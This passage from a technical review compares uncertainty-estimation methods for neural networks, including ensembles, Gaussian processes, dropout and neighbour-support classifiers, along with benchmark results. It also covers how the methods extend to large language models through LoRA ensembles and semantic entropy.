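| Where classes overlap | Little disagreement, high expected entropy | The same | Low variance if there are many examples | IMK |
| Needed at prediction time | Several networks | One network, with a distribution over its weights or several random passes | One network and some reference points | One network, stored activations and labels, and a neighbour search |

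Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, compared an ensemble, dropout and a Gaussian process on networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They point out that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so it rises on an unfamiliar input only if the members respond differently there. A Gaussian process makes that comparison, but it can't detect an unfamiliar input that feature collapse has placed among familiar ones.

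For each case, the Gaussian process needed one network evaluation, the ensemble five and dropout 20. Even with these extra evaluations, the spread of the predictions is only a rough estimate. Tangsali and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, the estimated standard deviation has a typical error of about 35% for five ensemble members and 16% for 20 dropout passes.

### Where disagreement measures distance

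In some models, disagreement is itself a measure of distance from the training data. A Gaussian process uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If the kernel and the noise variance σ² are fixed, the posterior variance at x is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, kₓ contains those between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The labels don't appear in the formula, as Rasmussen and Williams note in their textbook chapter *Regression*. According to *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026), the same holds for the posterior covariance between two inputs.

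Suppose two training examples have the same input x, with kernel value k(x, x) = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.1. The mean prediction at x is 0.95 if both targets are 1 and 0 if they are 1 and −1, but the variance is 0.048 in both cases. With class labels instead of numbers, the support would be {A} if both labels were A and {A, B} if they differed.

The variance therefore corresponds to only one part of the epistemic classifier, the check for an empty support. With a single noise-free training example at distance d and the kernel exp(−d²/2), the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), so accepting inputs with a variance of at most 0.89 is almost the same as using a radius of 1.5. With more examples the two tests differ, because each additional neighbour lowers the variance, while a single neighbour is enough to make the support non-empty.

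Since the variance doesn't depend on the measured values, one can compute it before taking any measurements. *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) notes that this lets one choose measurement sites in advance. It also gives the main exception, which is that the variance does depend on the measured values when the robots use them to refit the kernel's settings. One such setting is the length-scale, the distance over which the function can change appreciably. At a distance of 1 from a single noise-free example, the variance is 0.63 for a length-scale of 1, but 0.11 for a length-scale of 3. The length-scale thus has much the same role as the radius.

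The linear ensemble's variance, α²‖Px‖², doesn't depend on the labels either, because they shift every member's prediction by the same amount. The variance is proportional to the squared distance from x to the span of the training inputs.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares deep ensembles with random network distillation for infinitely wide networks trained with a squared loss. In random network distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The training uses no labels, and the learner's error on a new input is used as a measure of the input's novelty. The paper proves that half the squared error of a learner with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. In the infinite-width limit, ensemble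 disagreement therefore contains no more information about the labels than this novelty measure does.

The variance still differs from that of a Bayesian posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) corrects this by adding a function to each member, and proves that in the same limit the modified ensemble is always more conservative than a standard one.

These results don't extend fully to ordinary classifiers. A finite-width network learns its hidden layers from the labels, so the labels affect both its distances and its disagreement. The softmax also makes disagreement depend on the prediction, because the same spread in logits produces a larger spread in probabilities near 0.5 than near 1.

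### One training example, two rankings

The distance to the span of the training inputs can be very different from the distance to the nearest example. Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, with one training example at (1, 0), and let a positive output mean class A. The example has target 1 and so belongs to class A. Its span is the whole horizontal axis. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the checked network predicts A, the results are:

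| Query | Distance from the example | Linear ensemble variance | Gaussian process variance | Verdict with a radius of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | IDK |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | IK |

All members of the ensemble predict 3 at (3, 0), but about 16% of them predict the other class at (1, 1). The radius and the Gaussian process rank the two queries in the opposite order.

Nonlinear models can also have zero disagreement at (3, 0). In a ReLU network of any depth without offsets, multiplying the input by 3 multiplies the output by 3, so all members that output 1 at (1, 0) output 3 at (3, 0). If the networks have offsets, members that agree at (1, 0) can disagree at (3, 0).

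Noise in the target affects the Bayesian variance but not the ensemble's. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 0.1, Bayesian linear regression gives a variance of x₁²/11 + x₂². This is 0.82 at (3, 0), 1.09 at (1, 1) and 1.45 at (4, 0), so predictions far enough along the x₁ axis are more uncertain than the prediction at (1, 1). The ensemble members all fit the same noisy target, so their variance on that axis remains zero.

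Which ranking is more useful depends on the true function. If it is x₁(2 − x₁), its value at (3, 0) is −3, and the IDK verdict prevents an error that the whole ensemble makes. If it is x₁ − 4x₂, its value at (1, 1) is −3, so the IK verdict is wrong, while the ensemble's disagreement gives some warning. The linear ensemble relies on the output continuing to change at the same rate, and the radius relies on the label staying the same over short distances.

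The better method has also varied across experiments on larger networks. On Vieira and colleagues' traffic data, the Gaussian process did better than the ensemble by reporting much more epistemic uncertainty. Tangsali and colleagues found the opposite for car aerodynamics. They trained networks on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, and tested them on estate cars. Ensemble disagreement separated the two body styles with an AUROC of 0.883, against 0.684 for the Gaussian process's epistemic variance. All methods were close to chance on notchbacks, which look more like fastbacks. The estate car result shows that measuring distance from the training data explicitly doesn't guarantee a stronger response to unfamiliar inputs.

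### Outside the training region

In Young's two-region example, the query is in region 1 and all the training examples are in region 0. With a small enough fixed radius, the support is empty and the verdict is IDK, while the members of Young's trained ensemble agree on a probability of 0.5.

Neither result gives a reason to trust a single label. The ensemble's total uncertainty is correct, and the only error is in attributing all of it to chance.

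The k-nearest rule makes the same error. It has to take its neighbours from region 0, where the labels are independent coin flips. Ten neighbours all have the same label only 0.2% of the time, so the verdict is almost always IMK.

A prediction can also be right when no training example is nearby. Suppose the label is A whenever two sensor readings add up to more than 10, and both readings lie between 0 and 10 in the training set. A network that has learned to add the readings correctly predicts A for (40, 50). But the closest possible training example, (10, 10), would be 50 units away, so any reasonable radius in the input space gives IDK. The members of an ensemble may place the class boundary slightly differently, but they would all predict A.

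The networks' agreement is weak evidence that the rule still holds at (40, 50). If readings above 20 came only from a broken sensor and their correct label were B, the training data would be the same, so the networks would be the same and would still agree. IDK would then prevent an error instead of rejecting a correct answer. Deciding between the two possibilities requires evidence beyond the training data, such as knowledge of the sensors or labelled examples with high readings.

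The verdict also depends on the layer in which neighbours are sought. Suppose a hidden unit outputs sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ − 10), which levels off at 1. Its activation is 0.9997 for a training example at (9, 9) and almost exactly 1 for the query at (40, 50), so in this layer the query has a close neighbour of class A and can get IK. Compressing the inputs this way removes an irrelevant difference if the rule holds, but is a harmful case of feature collapse if the sensor is broken.

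Tangsali and colleagues' tests on airfoils show that the harm in rejecting inputs outside the training range depends on the network. The networks were trained on airflow at wing angles between about −2.5° and 12.5°, then tested up to about 2.5° beyond either end. The ordinary network's average relative error rose only from 8.2% to 9.8%, while the error of the network with a Gaussian process rose from 8.5% to 15.0%. The Gaussian process's epistemic variance detected the new angles well, with an AUROC of 0.914, against 0.773 for dropout. Rejecting every new angle would have discarded many usable predictions from the ordinary network, but would have been easier to justify for the network with a Gaussian process.

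### Is "I may know" a lack of knowledge?

In a dense region that contains both classes, the support is {A, B} and the verdict is IMK. Well-trained ensemble members give probabilities close to the true class proportions, so they disagree little, but each member's prediction has high entropy. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) describes this as a noisy point at which all the models are equally uncertain. This uncertainty is usually defined as aleatoric, but Virani and colleagues treat IK, IMK and IDK as increasing degrees of epistemic uncertainty.

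One can test that order by taking the number of neighbours into account. Suppose that an input and its neighbours all have the same unknown probability of belonging to class A, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the following split of the total entropy, in nats, for an input that the network assigns to class A:

| Labels of the neighbours | Verdict | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
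|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | IDK | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1 A | IK | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| 50 A | IK | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.008 |
| 1 A, 1 B | IMK | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 5 A, 5 B | IMK | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 50 A, 50 B | IMK | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 50 B | IDK | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.008 |

The verdicts are not ordered by epistemic uncertainty. An input with one agreeing neighbour gets IK but has more epistemic uncertainty than any IMK case. IDK includes both the input with the highest epistemic uncertainty, which has no neighbours, and one of the inputs with the lowest, which has 50 neighbours that all contradict the network. For IMK, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as neighbours accumulate, and with 50 of each class almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

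*Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) makes a similar distinction for evidential networks. It classes vacuity (a lack of evidence) as epistemic uncertainty and dissonance (conflicting evidence) as aleatoric uncertainty. An empty support corresponds to vacuity, and a mixed support corresponds to dissonance.

Virani and colleagues justify their different classification by arguing that the training data may not make an input's true class observable, and that IMK means "additional information is needed". That information might be a further measurement that separates the classes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap when described by one feature but become separable when a second is added. What counts as aleatoric therefore depends on which features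 are available.

Suppose two kinds of pump fault produce the same temperatures, but one produces vibrations near 0 and the other near 5. With temperature alone, a faulty pump gets IMK. If an engineer also measures vibration and uses a radius of 1, a pump with a vibration of 5 can get IK. But if vibrations in each group vary by no more than 0.5 from these values, a pump with a vibration of 2.5 gets IDK, because it falls in the empty region that the new feature creates between the groups, at least 2 units from both.

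*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off: adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. If 100 examples are spread evenly over ten intervals of one feature, each interval contains ten. Dividing a second feature into ten intervals creates 100 cells, with an average of one example per cell. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that epistemic uncertainty typically increases with extra features, especially when they are not very useful.

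For a fixed set of features, IMK in a dense, truly mixed region indicates aleatoric uncertainty, because even the exact label probabilities would not determine the label. It makes sense to call this uncertainty epistemic only if another measurement would separate the classes, and for a fair coin there may be no such measurement. But IMK can also arise when a hidden layer merges classes that are distinct in the input. A better representation could then separate them without any new measurement, so the uncertainty comes from what the network has failed to learn.

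### What to do after each verdict

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of a system's uncertainty may not matter if the system has to give an answer. It matters when the system can decline or delay an answer, or when someone can gather more information.

An IDK verdict with an empty support is a reason to abstain for now and collect labelled examples near the query. More data from the same source will help only if that source sometimes produces such inputs. If it does so 0.1% of the time, 1,000 new examples have a 63% chance of including at least one. If it never does, the data must come from another source. Young calls the epistemic uncertainty sample-reducible in the first case and mechanism-reducible in the second. In the noisy two-region example, k labelled examples from region 1 reduce the epistemic part to at most 0.6ᵏ nats, which is below 0.01 after ten examples. *What Uncertainties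 Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) had already concluded that enough training data can remove epistemic uncertainty, except for out-of-distribution inputs.

If the IDK verdict comes from neighbours that contradict the prediction, an engineer should check the prediction and the neighbours' labels before collecting more data.

For IMK, the next step depends on the number of neighbours. If there are only a few, more data of the same kind will show whether the mixture is real. If there are many and both classes remain common at smaller radii, another feature is more likely to help. If no useful feature is available, the remaining options are to abstain or to report the probabilities. Predicting the most common label is sometimes better than abstaining. Suppose 90% of the neighbours have label A, the penalty for an error is 5 and the penalty for abstaining is 1.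 Predicting A has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining.

High disagreement in an ensemble suggests labelling examples near the query, since their labels would rule out some of the members' answers. Low disagreement with high entropy resembles IMK in a dense region and seems to call for new features or abstention. In Young's example, that would be the wrong advice because region 1 has no training data. An empty support would show this, but a procedure that chose new examples by the trained ensemble's disagreement would be very unlikely to sample there.

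## How do the methods compare in detection, calibration and cost?

A method can be good at finding a network's errors on familiar inputs but poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Neither ability guarantees that its probabilities will stay calibrated when the inputs change. In benchmarks that test many methods on the same data, a method's rank on one of these tasks is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

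### The 2019 case for ensembles

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison under dataset shift. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, temperature scaling, dropout and mean-field inference, the last two also in versions applied only to the last layer. The data were images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, at five strengths each.

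Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling's calibration error was low on ordinary images but much higher under strong distortion. Ensembles had the highest accuracy and, under strong distortion, the lowest calibration error. Five members gave most of the benefit, although adding more, up to 50, still helped. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the standard one under medium or strong distortion, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. The control is incomplete, because doubling the filters gives roughly four times the weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

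On rotated and displaced digits, however, mean-field inference did best under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. It was hard to train on the larger tasks. On the advertising data, dropout overtook the ensemble on Brier score once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the categorical entries. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome.

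Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that model the inputs or add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, because it is difficult to compare them fairly. The ensembles therefore performed best among methods that produce only class probabilities, and the result doesn't show how disagreement among ensemble members compares with distance from the training data as a way to judge predictions.

### Finding errors on familiar data

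Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared a wider range of methods, 19 in all, including ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and several distance scores. On ImageNet they tested all but DUQ, which was unstable there. Each method used the same 50-layer design with pretrained weights, and the researchers tuned its settings separately. If the ensemble members shared those pretrained weights, they may have differed less than members with separate random starts.

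Most methods had an AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones within 0.014 of that of the plain network's softmax score. Evidential and posterior networks did considerably better, but they also classified fewer images correctly, and their lead disappeared among networks of similar accuracy. Extra mistakes on inputs where a network is already uncertain can raise its AUROC, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean fewer accepted errors.

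Mucsányi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the acceptance rate and measured the area under the curve. Every method except the Mahalanobis score exceeded 0.91, and only a few did better than the plain network. When all inputs are familiar, there is little reason to spend extra computation on anything beyond softmax. In the tests of epistemic classifiers, support likewise had no clear advantage over a softmax threshold on clean data.

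### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To test detection, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean ImageNet images with an equal number of mildly corrupted ones. The corruption reduced classification accuracy by 27%, so a warning would have been useful. The Mahalanobis score detected the corrupted images best, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of this strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next higher strength. DDU came last with an AUROC of 0.675, behind the deep ensemble.

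That result is hard to reconcile with Gillis and Trappenberg's top-tier rating of DDU for detection. The choice of data may partly explain the difference. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10, the methods' rankings on nine of 13 tasks differed substantially from those on ImageNet, with rank correlations of 0.5 or less. A method's success on small images is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on larger ones.

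The results also depend on the definition of "unfamiliar". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet, counts an image as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Its "full-spectrum" tests add images of known classes with altered appearance, which a good detector should not flag. Flagging a blurred image of a dog therefore helps a method in Mucsányi's test but hurts it in the full-spectrum tests.

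For methods that produce several predictions per input, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of combining them into one score. The best score for detection was often not a measure of disagreement among the predictions. The strongest of these methods was the shallow ensemble, which puts several output layers on one shared set of hidden layers. When scored with the estimates from the standard entropy decomposition, it performed only as well as the plain network.

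The images explain only part of the high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates that Kirchhof and colleagues cite from this benchmark. Ambiguous images in ImageNet are also rarer, so some correlation is unavoidable. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, but the decomposed estimates had correlations of 0.78 or more. The Mahalanobis score and the plain network's softmax uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining separate scores like these, one for each type of uncertainty, instead of splitting a single score.

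A small benchmark from April 2026 shows calibration and detection side by side. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Their own method, VOLTA, compares an image's features with one learned prototype per class and then applies temperature scaling. SWAG, one of the rivals, samples networks from a normal distribution fitted to weights from the end of training, and the hyperbolic classifier measures distances in a curved space. These are some of the results, averaged over three training runs:

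| Method | Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 0.010 | 0.802 |
| Dropout | 0.019 | 0.842 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.777 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.045 | 0.856 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 0.092 | 0.861 |
| SWAG | 0.094 | 0.798 |

The best-calibrated method ranked fifth of ten in detection, and its calibration error was one-ninth of the best detector's. Dropout did well on both measures and SWAG did well on neither, which counts against the fundamental trade-off that Ray and Srivastava infer. Their case for VOLTA is also weaker than it looks. VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the rival networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself. In the paper's test of VOLTA's components, the full version had a calibration error of 0.024, higher than dropout's. The comparison table doesn't include a deep ensemble.

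### Far from the data, with the true answer known

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated their own data so that they could calculate the true label probabilities, which aren't available for photographs. The inputs are points in a plane, and the two classes overlap, with probabilities that depend only on the distance from the centre. The researchers trained six methods on between 250 and 10,000 examples and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predicted probability. They then tested the methods on points 80 to 120 units from the centre, where there are hardly any training examples, and on points 700 to 1,000 units away.

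Four of the methods use neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with Fellaji and colleagues' conflictual loss, an evidential network and dropout. The other two are a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet-process mixture. The mixture represents the density of each class's inputs as a sum of simple distributions, and the data determine how many there are.

Near the bulk of the data, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated, and their predictions moved closer to the true probabilities as the training set grew. Average uncertainty on test points rose for the evidential network and fell or stayed level for the others. Far from the data, the methods behaved very differently. The last column of the table comes from an extra dataset with two statistically identical classes, so the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere.

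| Method | Probability far from the data | Uncertainty there | With identical classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, conflictual ensemble, dropout | Close to 1 for one class | Almost always close to 0 | Probability varied greatly with settings and direction |
| Evidential network | Close to 1, or noisy around 0.9 | Mostly close to 0 | 0.5 with suitable settings, but uncertainty close to 0 |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High | About 0.5, but uncertainty close to 0 |
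| Dirichlet-process mixture | About 0.5, drifting towards 1 with more data | High | About 0.5, with an uncertainty of about 0.29 |

The networks' near-certainty is to be expected from Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks. If every member of an ensemble gives the same class a probability close to 1, the members can't disagree much. The conflictual loss doesn't prevent this, because it is applied only at the training inputs.

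A probability close to 1 can be correct. Under the formulas that generated the two main datasets, the odds in favour of one class are more than a billion to one at a distance of 100. In one dataset, the networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in the outer part of the test data. This match was luck, because the same kind of network still gave probabilities that depended on its settings when the classes were identical. The Gaussian process also failed with identical classes, because refitting its kernel as data accumulated reduced the variance almost to zero everywhere, including places without data.

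Grefsrud and colleagues point out that calibration and caution can conflict even in the simplest case. Suppose s of N examples at some input have label A. The unbiased estimate of A's probability is s/N, which is 1 after a single example of A. Adding one imaginary example of each class changes the estimate to (s + 1)/(N + 2), which is 2/3 after the same example. This estimate is biased, but only a bias of this kind can produce 0.5 when there are no examples. Calibration scores are averages over test data that mostly lie where examples are plentiful, so the choice of estimate hardly affects them.

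The three datasets are artificial and two-dimensional, and the researchers warn against generalising from them. They also found that networks with tanh units became more uncertain away from the data, but not consistently. The Gaussian process behaved well on the main datasets but may not on large ones. Ovadia and colleagues found Gaussian processes hard to train on ImageNet and the advertising data, and one in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network did no better than last-layer dropout. The two-dimensional experiment is strong evidence for the narrower conclusion that good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee that a method will detect the absence of data.

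### Calibration when conditions change

On ordinary ImageNet images, the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling had much lower calibration errors than the plain network in Mucsányi's benchmark. Both use a separate validation set, whose images resemble the test images. Under the mildest corruptions, calibration stayed about as good, and for some methods it improved. This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that calibration gets worse on distorted ImageNet images, because they tested five strengths of distortion and saw the largest errors at the highest strengths.

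A network can still usefully rank its predictions by likelihood of error after shift has made its probabilities badly wrong. On ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed nearly constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score, even when corruption had cut accuracy to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, it fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference.

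In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network whose dropout rates were learned during training. On this regression task, the ensemble gave better predictions but worse uncertainty estimates. The networks were trained on 85 simulated impacts of a car's bumper beam and tested on five more. Each method predicted the movement of a point on the beam over 101 time steps, with a band of two standard deviations on either side that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

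The ensemble's average error was 2.89%, against 4.50% for dropout, but its band contained the true value at only 42.2% of the time steps. On two of the test runs it did so at only 5% or 6% of them, because nine of the ten members agreed closely and shared the same error. Dropout's band contained the true value at every time step, so it was probably too wide for a 95% band. Its width was also little help in identifying which run to distrust, because the average varied only from 12.6 to 15.3 mm between runs and was narrowest for the run with the third-largest error. Five test runs and one measured point can't establish that dropout is better in general, but they do show that an ensemble's accuracy is no evidence that its spread is wide enough, as Vieira and colleagues also found with traffic speeds.

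### Where epistemic classifiers fit in

None of Mucsányi's 19 methods, Grefsrud's six or the ten in the *VOLTA* table relies on the labels of neighbouring training examples. The epistemic-classifier papers compared support with softmax thresholds but not with ensembles. These results therefore don't allow a direct comparison between support-based justification and ensembles.

A direct test could use the same trained network for the support check and as one member of an ensemble, with both filters set to accept, say, 80% of familiar validation inputs. The test would compare the filters' acceptance rates and the accuracy of the predictions they accept on familiar inputs, corrupted inputs and inputs from unknown classes. A large difference on familiar inputs would be surprising, because most methods were close to plain softmax in Mucsányi's benchmark. Corrupted inputs would be more informative,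 because a distance check may reject many correct predictions on them.

### What each method costs

The methods place their costs at different stages:

| Method | Training | Each prediction | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | One run | One pass | None |
| Deep ensemble of M | M runs | M passes | M − 1 networks |
| Dropout | One run | T passes | None |
| Mahalanobis score or DDU | One run, then one pass over the training set | One pass and a distance to each class | Class averages and covariances |
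| Support | One run, then one pass over the training set | One pass and a search in each chosen layer | Activations and labels of all training examples |

In Chavare's test, dropout needed a tenth as many training runs as the ensemble but five times as many passes per prediction (50 versus 10). Which method takes less compute overall depends on how many predictions the network will make.

A support check can need more memory than an ensemble but less arithmetic. Suppose there are a million training examples and the check uses the last hidden layer of the 50-layer network common in these benchmarks, which produces 2,048 numbers per example. At four bytes per number, the stored activations take about 8 GB. The network has about 26 million weights, or 0.1 GB, so an ensemble of five needs about 0.5 GB. One pass through the network takes roughly 4 billion multiplications, and comparing an input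 with all million examples takes about 2 billion. An exact check in this layer therefore needs about 6 billion multiplications, compared with 20 billion for the ensemble, although reading 8 GB from memory for a single input can take longer than the arithmetic.

The first block of the same network, however, produces about 800,000 numbers per image, so storing them for a million images would take 3.2 TB. Averaging each feature over the image cuts this to 256 numbers per image but discards the feature's location.

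### Cheaper ensembles

Several ensemble methods share weights or training between members. In BatchEnsemble, which Gillis and Trappenberg survey, all members use the same weight matrices, and each member has its own scaling factors for the rows and columns. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, each member adds only 2,000 numbers, so five members need 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. Prediction still takes about five times the arithmetic of one network. Snapshot ensembles save training time by raising and lowering the learning rate during one run and keeping a copy of the network after each cycle.

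Masksembles use a few fixed dropout masks, each of which defines one member. The designer chooses how much the masks overlap, from complete overlap, which gives a single network, to none, which gives separate smaller networks. Packed ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2022, divide each layer into M groups, one per member, with no connections between them. A layer widened from W to αW units then has α²W²/M weights. With α = 2 and M = 4, that is W², the same as in an ordinary network, but each of the four members is only half as wide.

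The shallow ensemble saves the most computation because it repeats only the output layer. In the 50-layer network, each extra output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes adds about 2 million weights and about 0.05% more arithmetic. The shallow ensemble's good result in Mucsányi's detection test does not fit well with Gillis and Trappenberg's view that the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from members in different basins. But because its members share their hidden layers, they also share any feature collapse.

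### Approximate neighbour search

The ball trees in Virani and colleagues' method save little time when each example has thousands of activations, because the balls overlap so much that a search can seldom skip one. Approximate methods search faster but miss some neighbours. One of them sorts the training examples into groups beforehand and searches only the groups nearest to the input. With a million examples in 1,000 equal groups, comparing the input with every group's centre and then with the examples in the ten nearest groups takes 11,000 distance calculations instead of a million.

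One way to compress the stored examples is to split each example's 2,048 numbers into 64 blocks of 32 and replace each block with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 typical blocks. Each example then takes 64 bytes instead of 8,192, and a million examples take 64 MB, but the distances are no longer exact.

Such errors are more serious for an epistemic classifier than for a score that counts neighbours. Suppose an input has 50 neighbours within the radius, 49 with the predicted label and one with another. If the search finds each neighbour with a probability of 0.95, it misses the one with the other label 5% of the time, which changes the verdict from IMK to IK. A count would barely change, from 49 out of 50 to 49 out of 49. Missing an input's only neighbour leads to IDK, a safer mistake. Searching more groups makes both errors rarer but takes more time. Restoring exact distances for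 the closest candidates still requires keeping the full 8 GB, though on disk rather than in memory if necessary.

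## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so in a narrow sense it is a classifier, and the entropy decomposition applies to each token. But users care whether the whole answer is right, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the entropy of the first token rises even though the model isn't uncertain about the answer.

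These methods also face practical obstacles. Few groups can afford to train several large models from scratch, as a deep ensemble requires. A support check requires storing activations for the training data, which would take about 8 petabytes for a trillion tokens at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. It also requires access to the training text, which many developers don't disclose.

### Ensembles of adapters

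One way to avoid training whole models is to start from a single pretrained model and train several small additions to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction:

W′ = W + αBA

Here α is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices with a small shared inner dimension r. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million entries, but with r = 8 the two thin matrices together have only 80,000. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five such adapters on LLaMA-13b, an open model with 13 billion weights. Each adapter took up 30 MB, compared with 25 GB for the model. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging the five adapters' predictions usually gave better accuracy and calibration than using a single adapter. Multiple-choice answers are classes, so these tests avoid the problem of free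 text.

Every member begins as the same network because B starts at zero. The random starting values of A make the members diverge during training, but they still share most of what the pretrained model learned, including its errors.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement this sharing costs. They trained their own character-level models together up to some point, then let copies continue on the remaining data in different orders. If the copies shared a fraction s of the training, the share of disagreement lost, relative to fully independent models, was about

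0.857 · s^0.445

Separating the copies halfway through therefore loses about 63% of the disagreement. Pairs of adapters added after 62.5% of the training disagreed two to four times less than full copies separated at the same point. Combined with the formula, this means the adapters kept only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. However, the models were small, and the adapters continued the original training. Learning a new task might have made them disagree more.

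To make adapters differ more, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) varies their rank, learning rate, random seed and the matrices they modify. It uses five adapters on open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The adapters' disagreement shows how far an answer depends on fine-tuning choices that the data don't determine, but they still share a frozen base model.

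Shared errors also affect how to interpret the entropy decomposition. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes the mutual information among adapters at each token and treats the adapters' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that this average includes any epistemic uncertainty that all members share. Young's trained ensemble had the same problem when all its members predicted 0.5.

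Larger language models disagree less, as Kirsch found for image classifiers, but this doesn't necessarily make ensembles less useful. In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, models with ten times as many weights disagreed roughly 24% to 37% less. The avoidable error that remained after pooling the members' predictions fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the total avoidable error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text can be.

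### Semantic entropy

A cheaper approach samples several answers from one model and measures how much their meanings vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this in three steps:

1. Sample answers to the same question, ten in most of their experiments.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
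3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace the group's probability. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.16 bits

If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be 3.32 bits, regardless of what the answers meant. If they all meant the same thing, the semantic entropy, which is calculated over meanings, would be zero.

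The entropy depends on how the second model groups the answers. For a question about when a television service was launched, it separated answers that gave the exact date from answers that gave only the year, so the entropy was high even though the answers agreed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic, using open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. For longer texts, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim.

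### Why repeated samples are not an ensemble

An ensemble compares the answers of different models. Drawing more samples from one model gives a better estimate of that model's own answer distribution but no information about what another model trained on the same text would answer. With a single predictor, the mutual information is zero by definition, so semantic entropy can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues don't try to. If a user asks for any prime number below 10 and the model gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, the semantic entropy is 2 bits, although every answer is correct.

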